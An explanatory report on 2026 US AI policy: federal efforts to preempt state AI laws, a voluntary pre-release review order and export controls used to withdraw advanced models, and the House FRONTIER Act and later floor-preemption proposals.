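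The White House also went back to Congress with a framework on March 20, 2026, that recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC said it offered little protection. In July the FTC, which had opened an investigation of OpenAI three years earlier, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement saying that existing federal law overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which courts need not accept.

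### Early access and export controls

While the administration fought state rules, it was growing more concerned about AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them, according to an AP report in Fortune (2026).

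Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do. He was expected to sign an order in May but changed his mind after last-minute lobbying, as Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) reported in *Trump signs order designed to give government early look at powerful AI models*. He signed a weaker one on June 2. The earlier version would have asked companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 90 days before release, according to NAM's summary of the Journal's report. The final order reduced that to about a month and kept the review voluntary. Anthropic called the order "an important step," although it was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

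The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with innovation and says the order will protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead. It does not present the order as a retreat. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* describes a fundamental change from the hands-off approach. The formal change was modest, because a company could still refuse. In 2025, OpenAI had proposed that companies cooperate with federal officials on security in exchange for protection from state law. The order resembled the first part of that trade, but the companies had yet to receive the protection.

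Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that these steps amounted in practice to licensing, even though the June order disclaims any such requirement.

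A formal license would at least have come with published standards and a way to appeal. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) uses "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when government handles a new technology with laws written for something else. Export controls fit that description well. They let officials act within days, but Congress did not design them to decide when a model is safe enough for the American public. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

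### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise on June 4, 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

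This was a much better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium because it was shorter, left them free to regulate many uses of AI, and gave the public some federal protection in exchange. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill taken from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said it focused on a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*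 (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, set terms for their own purchases of AI and regulate the businesses that use it.

The bill made little progress before the midterm elections. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By then, technology executives were warning urgently about AI's dangers and again asking for regulation, ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) called federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year." News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance before the elections concerned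 AI's effect on electricity bills, and described it as relatively toothless.

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), so they would write the next version. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption," in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for instance, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30.

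A federal floor would address the states' main complaint, because no resident would lose a stronger protection. It would give the companies much less than they asked for in 2025, since a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. It could also lead to lawsuits over which of two rules is "more protective." Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.
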